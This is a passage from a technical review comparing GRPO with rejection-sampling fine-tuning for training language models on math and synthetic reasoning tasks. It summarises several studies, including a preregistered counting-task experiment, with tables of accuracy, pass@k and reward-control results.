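In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO is essentially repeated fine-tuning on filtered samples. Each answer gets a single reward at the end, and GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in the answer, so it doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. With rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, its objective splits into a separate part for each.

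They tested the two parts separately and together, always sampling from the current model and giving every answer equal weight. The tasks were grade-school math (GSM8K) and Countdown, where the model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target.

| Training | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Countdown, Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 51.7% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 53.6% |
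| Wrong answers only | 55.3% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% |
| Both | 55.7% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 65.9% |
| GRPO | 55.9% | 37.7% | 78.2% | 71.4% |

Training on both kinds of answer came close to GRPO in three of the four cases, and on several larger models. Samineni and colleagues call this method supervised fine-tuning, but it lowers the probability of wrong answers, and many researchers would call that RL. The title's claim therefore depends partly on how RL is defined.

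The row for correct answers only is closer to what most people mean by RFT. On GSM8K, this method scored 4.2 and 3.3 points below GRPO. On Countdown, it scored 6.3 points above GRPO with the smaller model and 17.9 points below with the larger one. These results vary too much to support a general estimate of how much training on wrong answers adds, even when the samples are fresh.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) made the same split with a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The table shows results on the MATH test set.

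| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2% | 83.7% | 91.6% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 81.6% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 86.9% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 85.6% | 90.6% | 95.5% |

The model trained only on wrong answers, with no reward for correct ones, almost matched GRPO on a single attempt (pass@1). Training only on correct answers gave a slightly smaller gain at pass@1, and with four or more attempts the model did worse than before training.

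Zhu and colleagues explain this by how each update changes the model's scores for the next token. Suppose the model gives "6" a probability of 0.5, "7" a probability of 0.3 and "2" a probability of 0.2. If it samples "6" and the answer is wrong, the update lowers the score of "6" in proportion to 0.25 and raises the scores of "7" and "2" in proportion to 0.15 and 0.10. Each alternative gains in proportion to the probability the model already gave it. If the model samples "7" and the answer is correct, the update raises the score of "7" in proportion to 0.21 and lowers the scores of "6" and "2" in proportion to 0.15 and 0.06. This makes "2" less likely, even though it might also have led to a correct solution.

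This also suggests a limit on learning from wrong answers alone, since it can only shift probability to options the model was already reasonably likely to produce. That may be why this method failed completely on Countdown. Samineni and colleagues suggest that harder tasks need correct examples.

Wrong answers were very useful in Zhu's study, but problems with only wrong answers were harmful in Xiong's. The starting models may explain the difference. Zhu's model already solved 63% of MATH problems, so getting all eight answers to a problem wrong would have been fairly uncommon. Xiong's Llama model averaged 13% on its benchmarks. If every training problem had been that hard, all four answers would have been wrong 57% of the time.

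The kind of wrong answer may also matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that a model learns much more from near misses than from random errors, and proposes training a second model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

Training on wrong answers can also make a model's responses longer. Standard GRPO divides an answer's advantage by its length, so each token in a 2,000-token wrong answer gets half the penalty of a token in a 1,000-token one. In Samineni and colleagues' Countdown runs, wrong answers grew much longer under GRPO and under the method that used both correct and wrong answers, but not when the model trained on correct answers alone.

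### A preregistered test on a counting task

In the counting experiment described earlier, Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on generated problems about sets of integers. In one problem, the model has to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each result and give the median, which is 652.

Chaudhry first sampled eight answers to each problem from the starting model to measure its difficulty. There were three sets of training prompts:

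- Easy: 100 problems that the model got right at least six times out of eight.
- Mixed: 100 problems, about a third each of easy, medium and hard.
- Curated: the 73 mixed problems with at least one correct and one wrong answer, the only kind from which GRPO can learn.

For RFT, the starting model answered every prompt 192 times before training, and Chaudhry kept all the distinct correct answers. At each of its 300 steps, GRPO sampled eight new answers to each of eight prompts. Chaudhry ran each method three times per prompt set, with different random seeds, and tuned only RFT.

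Chaudhry recorded the hypotheses and the criterion for success on 7 September 2026, six days before training began. A difference counted only if it was more than twice the pooled standard deviation between seeds and had the same direction on a separate set of harder problems.

The table shows results on the ordinary test problems. Greedy accuracy is the accuracy of answers built from the most likely token at each step, and the next column gives the accuracy of single answers sampled at temperature 1. Pass@8 and pass@64 cover only the first 100 of the 300 test problems.

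| Model | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy of one sample | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.3% | 42.5% | 80.3% | 98.0% |
| RFT, easy | 65.9% | 53.5% | 83.3% | 94.0% |
| RFT, mixed | 69.6% | 54.4% | 84.9% | 96.3% |
| RFT, curated | 66.9% | 51.2% | 83.0% | 95.3% |
| RFT, curated, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 85.6% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3% | 70.1% | 87.4% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8% | 77.1% | 91.5% | 96.3% |
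| GRPO, curated | 77.8% | 76.3% | 92.7% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7% | 33.6% | 74.7% | 91.0% |
| GRPO, format reward | 63.7% | 60.3% | 82.7% | 94.0% |

On the curated prompts, GRPO's greedy accuracy was 10.9 points higher than RFT's, with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 15.1. This was the preregistered comparison, and it met the criterion. The plan called for equal numbers of samples, but GRPO drew 19,200 and RFT drew 14,016. After seeing the test results, Chaudhry added comparisons on the other two prompt sets, where both methods drew 19,200. GRPO led by 8.4 points on easy prompts and 9.2 on mixed ones, so the extra samples can't explain most of its lead.

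Most of the difference between the two methods came from hard problems. The starting model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the RFT models solved between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO model trained on mixed prompts solved 58%. Some of this gap may be due to how the two methods weight their training answers. Hard prompts made up 34% of the mixed set but supplied 7% of RFT's training answers. Chaudhry notes that limiting the number of answers per prompt might have narrowed the gap.

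RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the curated prompts than on the full mixed set. Chaudhry had predicted that curation would recover most of GRPO's advantage for RFT, and Lu and colleagues had improved SFT on images by selecting examples in a similar way. Curation made no clear difference to GRPO. By the end of training on the mixed prompts, between 61% and 70% of GRPO's groups of eight were all right or all wrong, so it already made no use of most of its samples.

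GRPO's answers were longer, and any answer that reached the limit of 4,352 tokens counted as wrong. This put GRPO at a disadvantage on the test set. Even if every cut-off RFT answer had been correct and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On the set of harder problems, between 20% and 55% of the GRPO models' answers hit the limit, and Chaudhry draws no conclusions from that set.

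### Rewards that ignore correctness

Two further GRPO runs tested whether any reward would have produced the gain. They used the mixed prompts and the same settings, but one gave rewards at random and the other gave a format reward to any complete response that clearly stated a final answer, right or wrong. Greedy accuracy fell from the starting model's 67.3% to 47.7% with random rewards and 63.7% with format rewards. The run with the same seed that rewarded correct answers reached 78.7%. So GRPO's gain in greedy accuracy depended on rewarding correct answers.

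This control is useful because Samineni and colleagues cite work in which Qwen models improved a lot after RL with random rewards. Chaudhry's result was the opposite, although each control was a single run.

The format reward raised single-sample accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than any version of RFT did. The RFT models' improvement on that measure may therefore have come from learning to finish and to state an answer clearly. Format also accounts for GRPO's gain on GSM8K, which none of these models trained on. The starting model scored 88.0%, the GRPO models scored between 92.7% and 93.3%, and the model trained with format rewards scored 93.2%.

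The same problem may affect Samineni and colleagues' starting scores. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct had already been tuned for math, yet it scored 0.07% on GSM8K before their training and more than 80% after it. The scoring program was probably rejecting the format of its answers. This affects comparisons between the trained models less, because every method had a chance to learn the format.

### How often the samples are refreshed

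Chaudhry also ran three rounds of RFT on the curated prompts, sampling from the current model in the last two. This raised greedy accuracy by 3.2 points over a single round, about 30% of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. Some of the gain may have come from longer training, since this version used about 300 more optimiser steps and 1,200 more answers. The gain is also not much larger than the 2.3-point changes that sometimes appeared when Chaudhry tested the same model on a different machine.

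Sampling frequency is the most likely reason Chaudhry and Xiong reached such different results. In Xiong's study, RAFT sampled from the current model in every iteration and achieved between 84% and 88% of GRPO's gain over the starting model. In Chaudhry's, GRPO drew new samples 300 times. Three rounds of RFT achieved 27% of GRPO's gain, and a single round on the same prompts achieved none. Three rounds is close to the number Meta used for Llama 2-Chat before it added PPO.

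The amount of data differed too. Xiong and colleagues drew on 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry's RFT models made four to eight passes over their answers to at most 100 problems. Tajwar and colleagues found that RFT gets worse when it makes many updates on the same samples. Running RFT on Chaudhry's task with new samples at every step could settle the matter, but Chaudhry did not run this experiment.

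The remaining 7.7 points of GRPO's lead have several possible causes. GRPO learned from wrong answers, compared the answers within each group, used a learning rate five times as high and drew more samples. Its three runs on the mixed prompts also took 27.1 GPU-hours of training, compared with 7.0 for RFT's, not counting the sampling that all the RFT runs shared. Chaudhry's design does not separate these causes. Ahmadian and colleagues' comparison gives some idea of how much lower-scoring answers contribute, because RAFT had equally fresh samples there and still trailed RLOO by two to five points on average. But that comparison used a preference reward, which may behave differently.

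Chaudhry's result applies to one synthetic task and one model. Even after tuning, single-round RFT didn't raise greedy accuracy clearly above the starting model's, so GRPO's lead over RFT is about as large as GRPO's gain over the starting model. The study therefore can't show that GRPO beats a version of RFT that works well, only that training carefully on a model's correct answers, collected once, can be a poor substitute for RL.

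### Reliability and coverage

RL could raise accuracy by making correct answers more frequent or by letting the model solve problems it could never solve before. Pass@k helps to tell these apart. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A problem with two correct answers out of 64 has a pass@1 of 3%, a pass@8 of 24% and a pass@64 of 100%. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves a problem, and pass@64 is closer to a measure of whether it can solve it at all.

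By this test, GRPO improved reliability but not coverage in Chaudhry's experiment. Single-sample accuracy rose from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%. With 64 attempts, however, the starting model solved 98.0% of the problems and the GRPO models solved between 95.7% and 96.7%. The difference is one or two problems out of 100, so there is no sign of a gain or a real loss. Some of the successes may be lucky guesses, because the program checks only the final number.

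Greedy decoding would have provided part of the gain in reliability without any training. The starting model's accuracy was 25 points higher with greedy decoding than with sampling at a temperature of 1, whereas the GRPO models' accuracy was nearly the same with both methods, except on the easy set. On mixed prompts, GRPO's gain is therefore 34.6 points for sampled answers but 11.5 for greedy ones. The smaller figure better measures GRPO's benefit to a developer who needs one answer.

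Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar pattern across several model families and RL algorithms, on math, coding and visual problems. RL-trained models did better with few attempts at each problem, but their base models overtook them with many. The base models could already produce the solutions that the RL-trained models found. Distillation from a stronger model, however, could add new ways of reasoning.

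A controlled study shows how RL can produce large gains without teaching a model new methods. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model to solve artificial arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards or in a direction chosen at random. Working forwards suits problems that ask for a result, and working backwards suits those that ask for an unknown starting value. The researchers then ran GRPO on longer problems.

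| Methods in the SFT data | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

GRPO taught the model that could already use both methods which one to use for each kind of problem, but models that could use only one did not learn the other. GRPO also made a method the model could already use more reliable on longer problems. For example, the backward-only model's accuracy on problems suited to its method rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. This gain required training on the longer problems, since GRPO on problems as short as those in the SFT data lowered the model's accuracy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not test RFT, which might also have taught the model to choose the right method. They also leave open whether much longer RL training on hard problems can produce new methods.

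### Choosing among many answers

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is correct, so it equals the accuracy of best-of-n sampling with a perfect selector. A high pass@k does not by itself show that best-of-n sampling from the starting model could replace RL. In Zhu's results, the starting model solved 76.0% of MATH problems within two attempts, almost the same as the 76.3% that the GRPO-trained model solved in one, but a user who receives two different answers still has to know which one to trust.

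During training, the program can check answers against the developer's answer key. A new math problem has no key, so the system has to select an answer another way, such as by using a reward model or taking the most common answer. These methods can be much worse than a perfect selector. In WebGPT, a reward model choosing among 64 answers did about as well as a perfect scorer would have done choosing between two. Taking the most common answer also fails when the correct one appears in only two of 64 samples.

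Some tasks do have a good selector. A programmer may have tests that reject faulty code, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof without a reference proof. Repeated sampling from the starting model is then a serious alternative to RL, but it uses more compute for every query. A GRPO model can use the same selector, though. With eight attempts and a perfect selector, Chaudhry's starting model would solve 80.3% of the problems and the GRPO model trained on mixed prompts would solve 91.5%. With 64 attempts, the starting model would do at least as well.
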